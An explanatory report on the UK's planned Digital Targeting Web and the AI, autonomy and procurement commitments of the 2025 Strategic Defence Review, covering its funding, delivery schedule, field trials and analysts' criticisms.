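# The Digital Targeting Web and the AI commitments in the UK's 2025 Strategic Defence Review

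## What is the Digital Targeting Web, and how is it meant to work?

The Digital Targeting Web is a planned set of connected digital services that would help the UK's armed forces find targets, decide what to do about them and act, regardless of which force owns the radar, the headquarters or the missile. The plan comes from the Strategic Defence Review of 2 June 2025, a full examination of British defence that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, ordered in July 2024. Three people from outside the Ministry of Defence (MOD) led it: George Robertson, a former defence secretary and NATO secretary general; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations, so the web is official policy.

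The UK government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) started from the view that the forces were still shaped for the decades after the Cold War, when they mostly fought non-state opponents. It called for a move to "warfighting readiness", meaning the ability to fight a long, intense war against a country with advanced forces, in the hope of deterring such a country from starting one. Much of its evidence came from Ukraine, where drones now kill more people than traditional artillery. It concluded that fighting power increasingly comes from networks of crewed and uncrewed machines and the data passing between them, which a count of ships and tanks does not capture. A defence official told the military publisher Janes that the Digital Targeting Web also drew on lessons from Gaza (Rozouvan, *UK SDR 2025*, 2025).

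The web is part of a larger redesign called the Integrated Force. The Army, Royal Navy and RAF have long planned, trained and bought equipment largely on their own, and the reviewers complained that the result "joins up only on the battlefield". Under the new model, the Chief of the Defence Staff, who gained command of the service chiefs in 2025, designs a single force and the services build their parts to fit. That force needs shared networks, cloud computing and data. The MOD already had a programme for these, the Digital Backbone, which the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) describes as an attempt to bring together 11 sets of digital services.

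Earlier attempts at digital reform had disappointed, which the reviewers blamed on the loss of central funding, a lack of common standards and a persistent shortage of people with digital skills. Grace Cassy, a member of the review team, wrote in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) that the MOD had given digital work lower priority to pay for long-running equipment programmes. The reviewers' remedy was a "single digital mission". To deliver a working targeting web by a fixed date, the MOD would also have to sort out the cloud, standards and staff the web needs.

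The web is supposed to speed up work on the foundations, but it also depends on them, so a delay to the foundations also delays the web. POST gave the same warning in its May 2026 briefing.

Recommendation 5 of the review contains the commitment "to deliver a digital targeting web in 2027", with a minimum viable product (a first version with enough working functions for people to use and test) available in 2026. According to the recommendation, the web requires access, "in whole or in part", to a Defence-wide Secret Cloud, a platform for storing and sharing information classified at Secret. The government pledged more than £1bn for the web. The recommendation does not specify how fast, accurate or widely connected the web has to be in 2027 to count as delivered.

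### Sensors, deciders and effectors

The Strategic Defence Review defines the Digital Targeting Web by the sensors, deciders and effectors it would connect. A sensor is anything that detects a possible target, such as a radar, satellite, drone or soldier. A decider is a person, working with or without software, who analyses the sensor data and chooses a response. An effector carries out that response, and can be a missile, aircraft, drone, jammer or cyber operation.

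Many military links run inside a single platform or service, as when a warship's radar guides that warship's missiles. The Strategic Defence Review gives an example of how the web could work across these boundaries. A sensor on a ship or in space might identify a target, and an F-35 aircraft, a drone or a cyber operation might then disable it. The reviewers expected this to provide more ways to respond and make it faster to choose between them.

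### The targeting cycle

Armed forces use "targeting" to mean a process that starts well before anyone fires a weapon and continues afterwards. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), describes it as identifying the effects that a military goal requires and matching capabilities to targets to achieve them. Those effects can come from explosives, from electronic warfare that blinds an enemy, or from an information campaign aimed at morale.

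British forces follow NATO's joint targeting cycle, which has six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance.
2. Staff develop targets, investigating candidates and proposing those that would serve the objectives.
3. Staff analyse which capabilities could produce the desired effect.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan the mission and carry it out.
6. Staff assess the result, which shapes the next round.

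Staff may begin work on a large or sensitive target days or weeks ahead, which is known as deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge during operations. It often uses a shorter sequence that fits inside the cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means noticing something that may be a target, fixing means establishing where it is, and tracking means keeping it under observation. The "target" step covers choosing the means of attack and getting approval. Engaging means carrying out the attack, and assessing means checking what it did.

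Each of those steps passes information to the next, and the MOD hopes to save time on these handovers. Tollast and colleagues point out that counter-terrorism campaigns might produce a planned operation once every few weeks, whereas a large industrial war might produce hundreds of targets a day. Staff who copy details between systems by hand will not keep up with that.

### Following the data

In March 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) set out what it still needs in *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026). The book is a list of problems for companies to solve, not a blueprint, and covers six challenges: sourcing and sharing data, combining it, supporting decisions, working at the edge (with forward units, far from headquarters), upgrading the system, and training the people who use it.

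The first step is sourcing data. A satellite image, a drone's video and an intelligence report about the same vehicle may sit on separate networks, at different classifications, and some may belong to allies. The MOD wants users to reach all of it without breaking the rules attached to each source. Rear Admiral Paul Stroude, director of capability at Cyber & Specialist Operations Command (CSOC), put data security at the top of his list, according to DSEI Gateway News in *UK outlines key requirements for Digital Targeting Web* (2025). He wanted data-centric security, which protects each piece of data as well as the network holding it, and "zero trust" designs, which don't give users or devices automatic access just because they are already inside the network.

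In the next step, data fusion, software would combine the reports into one feed, filter out noise and work out which reports concern the same object. This requires a shared catalogue of things and the relations between them, called an ontology, because one system may record a fuel lorry only as a numbered radar track while another identifies it as a lorry. The MOD asks for translation between labelling formats rather than a single format, so that older systems can stay in use. But it insists on keeping ownership of the ontology, a principle it calls "semantic sovereignty". This seems sensible, because a supplier that owned the definitions would be very hard to replace.

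AI has its first big role at this stage. The UK Ministry of Defence wants software that automatically identifies possible targets from every available source and presents them to users. It also wants software to help with target matching, which means pairing a target with an effector that can deal with it. For more complicated targets, such as an armed group's networks, analytical tools would look for weak points and compare physical attack with cyber or electronic options.

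At the decision support step, the commander gets the options. The MOD wants to replace long, static documents with maps, heatmaps and timelines. In its scenario for a future high-tempo war, machine learning ranks targets by risk and mission aims and recommends actions. Other software predicts enemy movements and redirects drones to keep watch. Human operators check the output. The system would also keep an auditable record.

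All of this is harder for units in the field, because the enemy will be jamming links and destroying networks, and in the High North satellite coverage is limited even without an enemy. The MOD therefore wants units to carry some computing power with them, within tight limits on size, weight and electricity. When bandwidth drops, software would send the most urgent targeting data first. When the connection fails, the unit's equipment would store reports and forward them once the link returned, and the unit and the rest of the web would then reconcile their pictures of the battlefield. Every part of the web must also share the same time, or two sightings of one moving vehicle can look like two vehicles, so Stroude's list of wanted equipment includes deployable radio stations that broadcast a time signal.

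Assessment is part of the sequence the MOD wants to speed up, yet none of the Challenge Book's 18 focus areas deals with it in its own right. According to Tollast and colleagues, targeting runs in cycles because of feedback, since it makes little sense to repeat an attack in the same way if the method did not work. The MOD has tried this step in the field. Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin of CSOC described a March 2026 exercise in Norway to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK's digital targeting web tested with UK Commando Force in Norway*. Commandos received data through the web, passed it to an allied F-35 and linked to a rocket launcher, and damage assessments went back to them and to headquarters in the UK "in milliseconds". That is presumably how long the data took to travel, since working out what an attack has destroyed takes longer.

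The last two challenges are about upkeep. New tools will keep arriving, and any of them could disrupt something that affects safety or legality, so the MOD wants automated reviews that explain the effect of each change to the official responsible for the risk. It also wants to rehearse with simulated weapons before the real ones enter service. Training is difficult to set up because the practice version has to resemble the live system closely while running at a lower classification.

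Some of the parts exist as prototypes. The MOD's science laboratory, Dstl, has written algorithms that assign surveillance assets to targets as they appear, and has run a project in which people and AI agents shared the work of an operational headquarters. Dstl's *Building the Digital Targeting Web* also lists SAPIENT, a published British standard that lets AI-enabled sensors from different makers work together, and AI Passport, which similarly helps connect AI components to military equipment. Dstl gives no figures for how well the headquarters project performed, so the project is better evidence of what Dstl is trying to build than of how close it is to being ready.

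### An attack on an island base

POST gives a hypothetical example of the parts working together. A sensor on a Royal Navy ship detects several enemy drones approaching a British military base on an island, and the ship destroys some of them. The web has added nothing so far, because the sensor and the effector are on the same ship.

But some of the drones slip past. Software automatically sends the ship's preliminary identification to a nearby operational headquarters. People there examine it, confirm that the drones are a threat and order an RAF jet in the area to shoot down the rest. The ground forces at the base receive the same information, follow the situation and prepare their own air defences.

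In this version the software mostly carries messages. People confirm the threat, choose the effector and give the order. The Challenge Book outlines a more ambitious version, in which software might also combine the ship's data with other sensors' reports, rank the drones by the danger they pose, and propose the jet before anyone at headquarters had looked for one.

In a second example from POST, a ground radar detects a suspected tank, and the system alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position. The system then matches the tank to the best weapon nearby, which might be another tank, an armed drone or artillery. POST does not say who approves the shot in this case, although it describes the web as a decision-support system for human operators.

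### Who runs it, and what feeds it

Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written answer of February 2026 that the Digital Targeting Web is not a "single, discrete" programme (Pollard, 2026, *Military Intelligence*). Much of the technology is already in service, and Brigadier Richard Alston of CSOC estimated that about 70% of what the web needs is available. He saw the difficulty as "orchestrating" it. The first deliverables are modest. An earlier answer, also headed *Military Intelligence* (Pollard, 2026), described them in outline as digital versions of selected targeting processes.

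CSOC is accountable for the results, while the National Armaments Director Group, which handles procurement, manages technical delivery and maintains the overall design. Each service remains accountable for its own targeting. Noah Sylvia and Laurence Thomson, in RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web*, note that CSOC coordinates but does not command, and has limited power to compel anyone. They worry that this decentralised approach, though it helps the MOD move quickly now, could entrench the services' separate habits, which the Integrated Force is supposed to end.

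Those services bring their own projects. The Army's Project Asgard, tested in Estonia, helps soldiers find and attack targets at much greater distances. The Navy's Maritime Fighting Web would link scattered ships with uncrewed and autonomous vessels. The RAF's Nexus passes information directly between aircraft and units on the ground. Stroude said the first version of the web would integrate Nexus and a Navy system called Strike Net, so early progress depends a good deal on software the services built for themselves.

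A loose collection of systems is easier to update than one giant system, which is attractive given the MOD's record with large digital projects. But it is harder to tell when the collection is finished. RUSI's commentators object that the web has no end state or discrete outcomes, which leaves little to judge it by except whether the forces are "more" integrated than before. The criticism is fair, because the MOD could publish a measure such as the average time from detection to decision without fixing the web's design.

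People also disagree about how new the idea is. Britain began trying to connect its forces this way more than two decades ago, under the name Network Enabled Capability. According to the UK Defence Journal, many policymakers the RUSI team interviewed see the web as essentially the same concept, finally put into practice.

Ukraine already uses a comparable system, DELTA, which its makers call a "combat digital ecosystem". It includes a module called Target Hub for planning and directing a unit's fire. According to Ukraine's digital ministry, DELTA supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. This strongly suggests that shared digital targeting can work in a major war, but DELTA is a weaker guide to the British plan because POST cautions that such systems differ in structure and purpose, and the MOD wants to join up land, sea, air, space and cyber operations while staying compatible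 with its NATO allies. Tollast and colleagues, writing after Ukraine's advances and the 2026 air campaign against Iran, still regard seamless connection between any sensor, any decider and any effector as "more a guiding vision than an operational reality".

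## What else did the review promise on AI, autonomy and new technology, and what has happened since?

Recommendation 29 of the Strategic Defence Review covers the machines and software that a targeting web would connect. The review made a shift towards AI and autonomy an "immediate priority" for the conventional forces. The UK government justified this by pointing to the war in Ukraine, which suggested that such systems could be more accurate and more lethal while costing less. The review also made narrower pledges, most with a date or a sum of money attached, which are easier to check than the broad aim.

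Most of the evidence on what has happened since the review comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published months late on 30 June. The MOD is reporting on its own work, so the plan is better evidence of money allotted than of things done. The first annual update is not due until July 2027. According to *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), a survey dated 1 September by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, Andy Burnham had by then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting had become the third defence secretary since the start of the summer. The new ministers have room to change course, because the plan's figures are indicative and the MOD reserves the right to defer or cancel any programme in it.

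| Pledge | Deadline | Position at 30 June 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Defence Innovation, with at least £400m a year | December 2025 | Running since July 2025 on £400m a year | Met |
| At least 10% of equipment procurement on novel technologies | Every year | 12% planned for 2026/27 | Met on paper, with no actual spending to check |
| Faster buying, including contracts within three months | March 2026 | New system launched in April 2026 | Slightly late; results unknown |
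| Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre | February 2026 | Opened in Swindon in June 2026 | Apparently late |
| Digital Warfighter group | July 2026 | Work "underway" | Unfinished |
| Protected Defence AI Investment Fund | None in the review's overview | £100m for Taskforce RAID | Changed |
| Shift to AI and autonomy | "Immediate priority" | Over £5bn for autonomous systems by 2030 | Begun |

### New organisations and the AI fund

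UK Defence Innovation is the clearest success. The agency looks for useful commercial technology, including products first made for civilians, and tries to get it to the forces quickly. The UK Ministry of Defence launched it on 1 July 2025, five months ahead of the deadline, and expected it to be fully operational a year later. Its ringfenced budget is £1.6bn over four years, the minimum the reviewers asked for. Because the budget stays at £400m a year, inflation will reduce what it buys.

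The agency has set up a team for urgent operational problems and regional teams to find small firms. It also helped fund Proteus, a full-size autonomous helicopter designed partly to hunt submarines. The reviewers wanted the National Armaments Director to set "ambitious targets" for getting inventions into service and buying them in quantity. The investment plan contains no such targets, so it is hard to tell whether the agency is doing better than the innovation teams it replaced.

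The Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre was supposed to reach "initial operating capability", the first usable stage, by February 2026. It opened in Swindon in June 2026, according to the UK Government's press release *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces* of 30 June 2026. A small team may have started work before the building opened, in which case the MOD could fairly claim to have met the deadline, but the plan gives no earlier date.

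The centre has £310m over four years. Its main job in the plan is to set common standards, so that drones from different makers can share data and work with the targeting web. The press release presents it as Europe's biggest drone testing site, which is a more visible role but probably a less important one. The centre will also try to find a way through the regulations on testing and using autonomous machines. A separate Uncrewed Systems Taskforce is supposed to work with industry to field equipment within weeks, but the plan gives no budget for it.

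The Digital Warfighter group has made less progress. The reviewers wanted a group of regulars, reservists, civilians and industry staff who would deploy beside conventional troops, analysing data and adapting AI tools and drones during an operation. The group was to have its own freedoms on recruitment and pay, to ease the shortage of digital skills. On 30 June 2026, shortly before the July deadline, the UK Ministry of Defence said only that work on establishing the group was underway. It gave no headcount and did not mention the pay freedoms.

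The AI Investment Fund has changed the most. The review's overview called for a protected fund but didn't specify an amount. The investment plan's summary has "AI investment fund" in brackets after the name of Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), a new body the government announced in June 2026. RAID reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and has a ringfenced £100m over four years. That averages £25m a year, or about 0.04% of the MOD's 2026/27 budget.

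RAID will spend the money on four problems that the military commands have put first:

- automating parts of operational planning, so that staff can produce and revise plans faster
- using AI to run swarms of uncrewed machines
- combining intelligence reports quickly and reliably enough to support decisions
- building a live picture of radio and radar signals in places where an enemy is jamming them

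Each project is a "sprint" of six to nine months. To keep up that pace, RAID has what the UK Ministry of Defence calls "permissions and operating freedoms", but the plan does not list the rules RAID is exempt from. This is a serious omission because skipping a safety or legal review of targeting software could lead to deaths, while skipping a competitive tender risks wasting some money.

### What the 10% rule covers

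The reviewers proposed that the MOD sign contracts for major platforms such as ships within two years, for upgrades within one year, and for fast-moving commercial technology within three months. Projects worth more than £20m had been taking an average of 6.5 years to reach a contract. To stop major platforms from taking the money meant for fast-moving technology, the UK government promised to reserve at least 10% of the equipment procurement budget for "novel technologies" each year.

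The MOD launched the new buying system in April 2026, a month after the deadline. By the time of the investment plan, officials had chosen to use at least one of its six "commercial pathways" for more than 300 new procurements. That figure doesn't measure how long the contracts took.

Neither the review nor the plan defines "novel", though they give AI, autonomy, quantum technology and directed energy weapons, such as lasers, as examples. The UK Ministry of Defence nevertheless says it has met the target. It plans to spend £2.1bn on novel technologies in 2026/27, rising to £3.2bn in 2029/30, which it says is 12% and 16% of equipment procurement.

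The plan does not state the budget behind these percentages. Dividing the sums by the percentages implies a budget of about £17bn for 2026/27, so the 10% minimum would be roughly £1.7bn. Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026) gives the MOD's whole capital budget for the year, which includes equipment, as £26.6bn, and £2.1bn is only about 8% of that.

A bigger doubt is what the MOD has counted. The largest category in the first year is "Other", at £910m, and the plan does not explain what is in it. The named categories (AI and autonomy, uncrewed systems, novel weapons, cyber and space) come to about 7% of procurement in 2026/27 and 8% the year after, and reach 10% only in 2028/29. Some of the "Other" spending may well be novel, but the MOD's claim depends on it for the first two years.

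The MOD has also separated the 10% rule from the three-month fast track that the reviewers tied it to. It now counts novel technology across the whole equipment programme and does not say how much of the money will go through quick contracts. No one can yet compare the plan with actual spending, because the rule first applies to the 2026/27 financial year, which ends in March 2027.

### The high-low mix

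The House of Lords Library notes that the review expects all three services to operate a "high-low mix", which combines a few sophisticated, expensive machines with many cheaper ones. In practice, the expensive machines often have crews and the cheaper ones do not.

Atlantic Bastion is the Navy's plan to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. Crewed Type 26 frigates would work with uncrewed vessels on and below the surface, and AI would help interpret the underwater sounds they pick up. Richard Scott (2026) reports in *UK DIP 2026* that the government is keeping its existing commitments to frigates and nuclear submarines as it adds uncrewed vessels. But it has dropped two future crewed designs, the Type 83 and Type 32, in favour of a mixed fleet.

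In the Army, Project NYX would pair Apache attack helicopters with armed autonomous drones. The UK Ministry of Defence has set aside £220m and expects up to 24 of the drones by 2030. The RAF wants Collaborative Combat Aircraft, autonomous jets that would fly ahead of piloted fighters, extend the reach of their sensors and carry extra missiles. It has an initial £300m over four years and aims to fly a demonstrator by 2030. The planned piloted fighter, which Britain is developing with Italy and Japan, gets £8.6bn over the same period, so most of the money still goes to the RAF's "high" end.

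The same logic applies to ammunition. Firing expensive missiles at cheap drones is hard to sustain if the enemy has plenty of drones. The RAF has already fitted Typhoon jets with a weapon that destroys drones at a fraction of the usual cost.

The Army may lose old equipment before its replacement arrives. It will begin retiring its Wildcat reconnaissance helicopters in 2027, and the MOD is relying mainly on NYX and Project CORVUS to fill the gap. CORVUS is due to supply up to 24 surveillance drones by 2029. If either project is delayed, the Army will have fewer ways of finding targets at the time when the targeting web is supposed to be linking those systems together.

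### Ten times more lethal than what?

The review's best-known number is the "ten-fold increase in lethality" for the Army. It would come from the "recce-strike" model, in which units use drones, other sensors and software to find the enemy at long range and hit them quickly. The UK government uses "lethality" to mean combat power, both disruptive and destructive. The increase is "measured against a conventional armoured brigade model", according to a footnote. A brigade is a formation of several thousand soldiers.

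This seems to mean that a formation organised in the new way should have ten times the combat power of a traditional one built around armoured vehicles. That is a narrower claim than the "10x more lethal" British Army in the defence secretary's foreword. The footnote gives a baseline but no unit of measurement, such as targets destroyed per day, range of attack or time from detection to strike. The reviewers separately told the MOD to establish and track a measure of the armed forces' lethality. The investment plan, published a year later, repeats the ten-fold aim without providing such a measure.

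The funding does not make the aim any clearer. The plan promises over £20bn for "land lethality", which is more than the £19.2bn for the entire land domain, so the label must cover nearly everything the Army is buying and some items from other budgets. Much of this equipment is traditional. An MOD official told Janes that "we're spending like crazy" on Boxer, Ajax and Challenger 3, all crewed armoured vehicles. They account for £4.4bn over four years, compared with £370m for Project Asgard, the Army's main recce-strike system.

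### The drone and AI money

In the UK Government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, the minister told MPs that he had moved a further £1bn within the plan to reflect how countries now fight. The headline figure for autonomous systems is over £5bn in the four years to March 2030. The items with a published price total about £4.8bn. Half of that is for two naval programmes, the mixed fleet (£1.3bn) and autonomous minehunting (£1.1bn). As well as drones, the fleet money covers work on the Common Combat Vessel, a ship intended to control uncrewed vessels.

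It is unclear whether this fulfils an earlier promise. A summary leaflet, the UK Government's *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), announced a "doubling" of investment in autonomous systems during this Parliament. A nearly identical sentence in the review's current text, updated on 8 July 2025, omits the doubling and promises only to "invest in world-leading innovation in autonomous systems". Neither document gives a starting figure against which to measure a doubling. The UK Government's *Major 5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, a press release about the review, put the sum at more than £4bn this Parliament. The later £5bn covers a different period, so it may not be an increase.

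The same press release promised nearly £1bn for directed energy weapons this Parliament, including the DragonFire laser for Navy destroyers. The investment plan includes £490m for them from April 2026. Earlier spending may explain part of the gap, but the MOD has not reconciled the two figures.

There is much less money specifically for AI than for drones. Besides RAID, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) lists £100m for Project FRONTIER and related work, which supplies decision-support software and prepares the department for more powerful AI. It also lists £80m for software that helps Army commanders make decisions and £20m for analysing underwater surveillance data. Including RAID, the four items total £300m. Drone Wars UK gives a far higher total, "over £5bn for military AI systems", which does not match any figure in the plan. The nearest official category combines AI and autonomy without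 separating the two, and comes to about £3.6bn over four years. The MOD argues that its real investment in AI is much larger than the named projects because AI is built into jets, ships and the targeting web. That is probably true, but it also means nobody outside the department can work out how much Britain is spending on military AI.

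## How much money is behind the targeting web, and is it on schedule?

The MOD plans to spend £1.8bn on the Digital Targeting Web in the four years to March 2030, and much more on the web and the Digital Backbone together in the five years after that. The MOD has not yet missed a formal deadline, because the first version is due by the end of 2026 and the main commitment is for 2027. But with less than a month of 2026 left, there appears to be no public confirmation that the first version exists. The MOD now expects the web to reach full capability only in the 2030s.

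### From £1bn to £1.8bn

The Ministry of Defence first promised "more than £1 billion" for the web on 29 May 2025, four days before the review, in the press release *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. It gave no period or breakdown for the spending. The ministry mentioned the government's plan to raise defence spending to 2.5% of GDP, which suggests that the money would come out of a growing budget, but did not say whether any of the £1bn was extra. Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025) reported the £1bn as a commitment in the review.

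Rear Admiral Stroude told an industry audience that the web's budget would have to cover some of the early costs of the Secret Cloud, according to DSEI Gateway News. Sylvia and Thomson reported for RUSI in October 2025 that the teams building the web would have no dedicated money until 2027, the year the web was due. Until then, companies would have to work under existing MOD contracts, or invest their own time and hope to be paid later. This favours large firms, which can afford to wait for payment.

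The Defence Investment Plan raised the figure to £1.8bn. Janes called this "additional" money, but the plan calls it only "investment", though it uses "new investment" for other items such as the Typhoon upgrade. The more cautious reading is that £1.8bn is the four-year total and includes whatever remained of the original £1bn. The MOD never said what period the £1bn covered, so nobody outside the department can calculate the actual increase.

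### What the money is for

| Spending line | April 2026 to March 2030 | April 2030 to March 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8bn, with £740m itemised | No separate figure |
| Digital Backbone | £5.5bn, with £420m itemised | No separate figure |
| Both together | £7.5bn | At least £17bn |

The separate lines for the first four years add up to £7.3bn, which is £200m less than the combined line. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that its rounded figures may not sum, but rounding two numbers and their total to the nearest £100m can't produce a gap that large. The combined line probably includes some spending that neither separate line covers.

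The itemised sums are for what the plan calls the "most transformative" investments. They total £1.16bn, which is close to the 2025 figure of "more than £1 billion" and may explain where it came from, although the MOD has not said so.

The £740m for connecting sensors, deciders and effectors covers targeting tools, imagery analysis, mapping for units in the field, the Secret Cloud, and more resilient position, navigation and timing signals. The cloud will serve the whole department, and the plan justifies the work on navigation and timing partly by its importance to British trade and industry. So even the itemised money isn't all for targeting. The plan does not itemise the remaining £1.06bn.

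The £420m is for the Digital Backbone. An MP asked what the rest of the Backbone's £5.5bn would buy, and Pollard answered in July 2026 that it pays for the department's common infrastructure, including secure networks, data centres, cloud platforms and cyber defence. He described the £420m as a package of four urgent measures within that programme, meant to make the Backbone more resilient through better cyber defence, cryptography and gateways (which control the data passing between networks). He withheld further detail on security grounds. The investment plan had said the same £420m would improve connectivity and replace fragmented networks with a single platform. If Pollard's description is right, most of that replacement will have to be funded from the other £5.1bn.

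### How firm the figures are

The two periods total £24.5bn, about 70% of it after March 2030. The MOD would have to raise its average spending on the web and the Backbone from under £1.9bn a year to at least £3.4bn. If the web kept its present share, it would get roughly £4bn of the later money, but the plan does not commit to any split.

The £17bn is not a budget, because the UK Ministry of Defence has deliberately left spending after 2030 unallocated so that it can buy technology that does not exist yet. The government will decide on funding for the next Parliament at the next spending review. This is a sensible way to buy software, but it also means that a different government could drop the figure without breaking a contract.

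The money before 2030 is firmer but still at risk. The MOD is relying on £10.7bn of savings over the four years, and it classes about £8.4bn of these as being at "lower maturity". Its central contingency is just under £5bn, which also has to cover inflation and cost overruns. If the MOD failed to make most of the less mature savings, it would have to cut or delay something. The web is vulnerable because the MOD has cut digital work before to pay for ships and vehicles, as Cassy complained, and the plan's section on the web does not mention ringfenced funding.

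At a House of Commons committee hearing, the chair also asked ministers whether the plan had received £28bn less than it needed. Lucy Rigby, the chief secretary to the Treasury, replied that ministers did not recognise the figure and that, as she understood it, nobody had formally asked the Treasury for that amount. She added that the government had provided an extra £15bn over four years. A department can need more than it formally requests, so her answer doesn't settle how large the gap was.

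### Waiting for the plan

The investment plan was due in autumn 2025 but did not appear until 30 June 2026, according to the technology trade body techUK (2026). The delay mattered because the MOD had left the web's main buying decisions to the plan. In December 2025 Pollard told Parliament that, since mid-June, the MOD had signed no contracts for the web's capabilities or equipment and had only hired some short-term outside help with planning.

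In April 2026 an MP asked in an urgent question how the government would fund the review. Hansard's *Strategic Defence Review* (2026) records Pollard's reply that the investment plan would deliver on the review's vision. In May POST warned that further delay to the plan might affect the web's delivery and capabilities.

The MOD kept working on the web in the meantime. Maria Eagle, then a defence minister, had already said in June 2025 that there would be no single supplier or tender, and that the MOD would set up a series of "accelerators" instead. She announced a first industry day for 18 July. The *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* followed on 20 March 2026, as the basis for a further 12 months of talks with industry. It is to be updated every quarter. On that timetable, the MOD will still be discussing its needs with companies in March 2027, the year in which it has promised to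 deliver the web.

John Healey, who had announced the web, and Dan Jarvis, who signed the investment plan's foreword, had both left the post of defence secretary by 1 September, according to Drone Wars UK. The government's website now labels the plan a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The label does not cancel any funding, but the ministers who chose these figures no longer have to defend them.

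### Project Asgard

Project Asgard, the Army's recce-strike system, is the part of the wider effort that soldiers have used most. It links armoured vehicles and other existing equipment with drones, AI and new software. In May 2025, before the review came out, the Army took parts of it to a large exercise in Estonia. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) calls the exercise Spring Storm, and POST calls it Hedgehog. The whole British deployment involved more than 2,500 personnel and 300 vehicles over four weeks, but the MOD does not say how many of the soldiers used Asgard.

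The Army spent £100m on Asgard over two years and has £70m for 2026/27, presumably part of the £370m allotted for the four years to 2030. British troops stationed in Estonia now use the approach. After 2030 the Army wants to extend the Asgard network to all its crewed and uncrewed systems, which will require new radios and data systems across the force.

The case for Asgard rests largely on speed. The UK Ministry of Defence says that it is reducing the time British forces in Estonia take to detect a target, decide and strike, and that it lets the Army do so "faster than any adversary". The investment plan gives no times for either claim. To support the first, the MOD would need to publish how long the process took before and after Asgard, with the same starting point and the same human approvals in both cases. The comparison with adversaries would be much harder to establish, since Russia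 is unlikely to share its own times. Asgard may well be faster, because computers pass on target data more quickly than people reading it out over a radio, but the size of the improvement is unknown. (Some critics object to faster targeting on legal and ethical grounds, which the next section takes up.)

### The trial in Norway

The MOD tested the "first evolution" of the web itself in the March 2026 exercise with commandos in Norway. Air Vice-Marshal Strasdin told Rozouvan that the MOD had sent software engineers to work beside the commandos.

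The trial was useful evidence because data crossed between services, between countries and between a trench and a headquarters, which are the gaps the web is supposed to close. But the engineers were there and could presumably see what went wrong and fix it quickly, so the trial can't show whether a unit could run the system without them. Strasdin's account also leaves out how many targets the system handled, how often it failed and whether anyone was trying to jam it.

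The web's second use was in May, by the Army, as part of Project Asgard in Exercise Arrcade Strike. Hundreds of soldiers took part, according to Janes.

The systems in these exercises do not yet work together fully. Pollard said in July 2026 that the MOD was still aligning the web, Asgard, the RAF's Nexus and another project called Boyd to common standards, and that full interoperability was the "intent". He gave no date for connecting the web with NATO allies either. In a separate answer two days later, he said the MOD was building in compatibility throughout development rather than planning to achieve it on a single date. This is a reasonable way to design a network, but allies still need to know when they can start sending data.

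### Does the first version exist?

Ministers kept to the promise of a minimum viable product in 2026 but gave few details. In December 2025, Pollard said that the MOD was still defining what the first version would contain. When an MP asked in April 2026 for the month of delivery, the Ministry of Defence's reply, *Navy* (2026), gave only the year. Strasdin had been slightly more specific in March, promising an "incremental uplift" on the Norway version towards the end of 2026.

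In the investment plan's entry on the Secret Cloud, the UK Ministry of Defence says that "a minimum viable product will be available later in 2026". The sentence's placement suggests that this means the cloud, though it could mean the web. If it means the cloud, the first version of the cloud was due only in the same months as the first version of the web, which depends on it. Sylvia and Thomson wrote for RUSI in October 2025 that the cloud should reach full capability soon, after apparently missing two deadlines.

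On 3 November 2026 RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a longer study by Sylvia, still described the first version as something the government had committed to deliver. The MOD may have a working version that it has not announced, or it may count an improved version of the Norway system as the first version. Ministers described the contents only as the digitisation of "selected targeting processes", so almost any working software could meet the promise.

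The date for the finished web appears to have moved further. In October 2025 a RUSI paper interpreted the government's commitment as full operational capability by the end of 2027. Pollard said in December that there was no target date for full implementation, and in January 2026 that there would not be one, because Britain's targeting has to keep changing to stay competitive. The investment plan later listed "full operating capability" among its major investments for 2030 to 2035. Either the date has slipped by more than two years or the RUSI paper read more into "deliver a digital targeting web in 2027" than ministers intended.

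Officially, a wider web across the armed forces is still due in 2027. When an MP asked in January whether this was on schedule, Pollard replied that the MOD was "progressing plans" and would monitor the work to keep it on track. The MOD has not said what the 2027 version must be able to do, and constant change doesn't explain why, though it is a good reason to avoid a final completion date.

### What analysts have made of it

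The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, published one of the more sceptical early reactions, *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare*. The paper called the review strong on rhetoric and agreed with the academic Joe Devanny that it was "light on details". It also argued that Britain's ideas about future war looked like a rediscovery of the "revolution in military affairs". That theory, popular in the United States in the 1990s, held that sensors, precision weapons and computer networks would transform war and give a decisive advantage to whoever combined them first.

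The targeting web does resemble the older idea, but Ukraine's DELTA suggests that the idea is still a good one. Delivery is more worrying, because Britain's two decades of trying suggest that the obstacles lie in how the MOD organises and buys things.

Sylvia and Thomson reached much the same view for RUSI in October 2025. They worried that CSOC and the National Armaments Director Group might pursue conflicting aims, and suggested that the Chief of the Defence Staff's headquarters might have to issue orders to the services. The MOD also lacked a clear picture of its own digital systems, which made it hard to plan connections between them.

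Procurement was the RUSI paper's other main concern. The MOD had often written detailed requirements without understanding the technology or what its users needed. It now wanted to work much more closely with companies and let them lead on standards. The paper described this as an improvement but warned that suppliers might shape the standards to suit their own products. A planned test and reference centre would give firms one place to check that their products fit.

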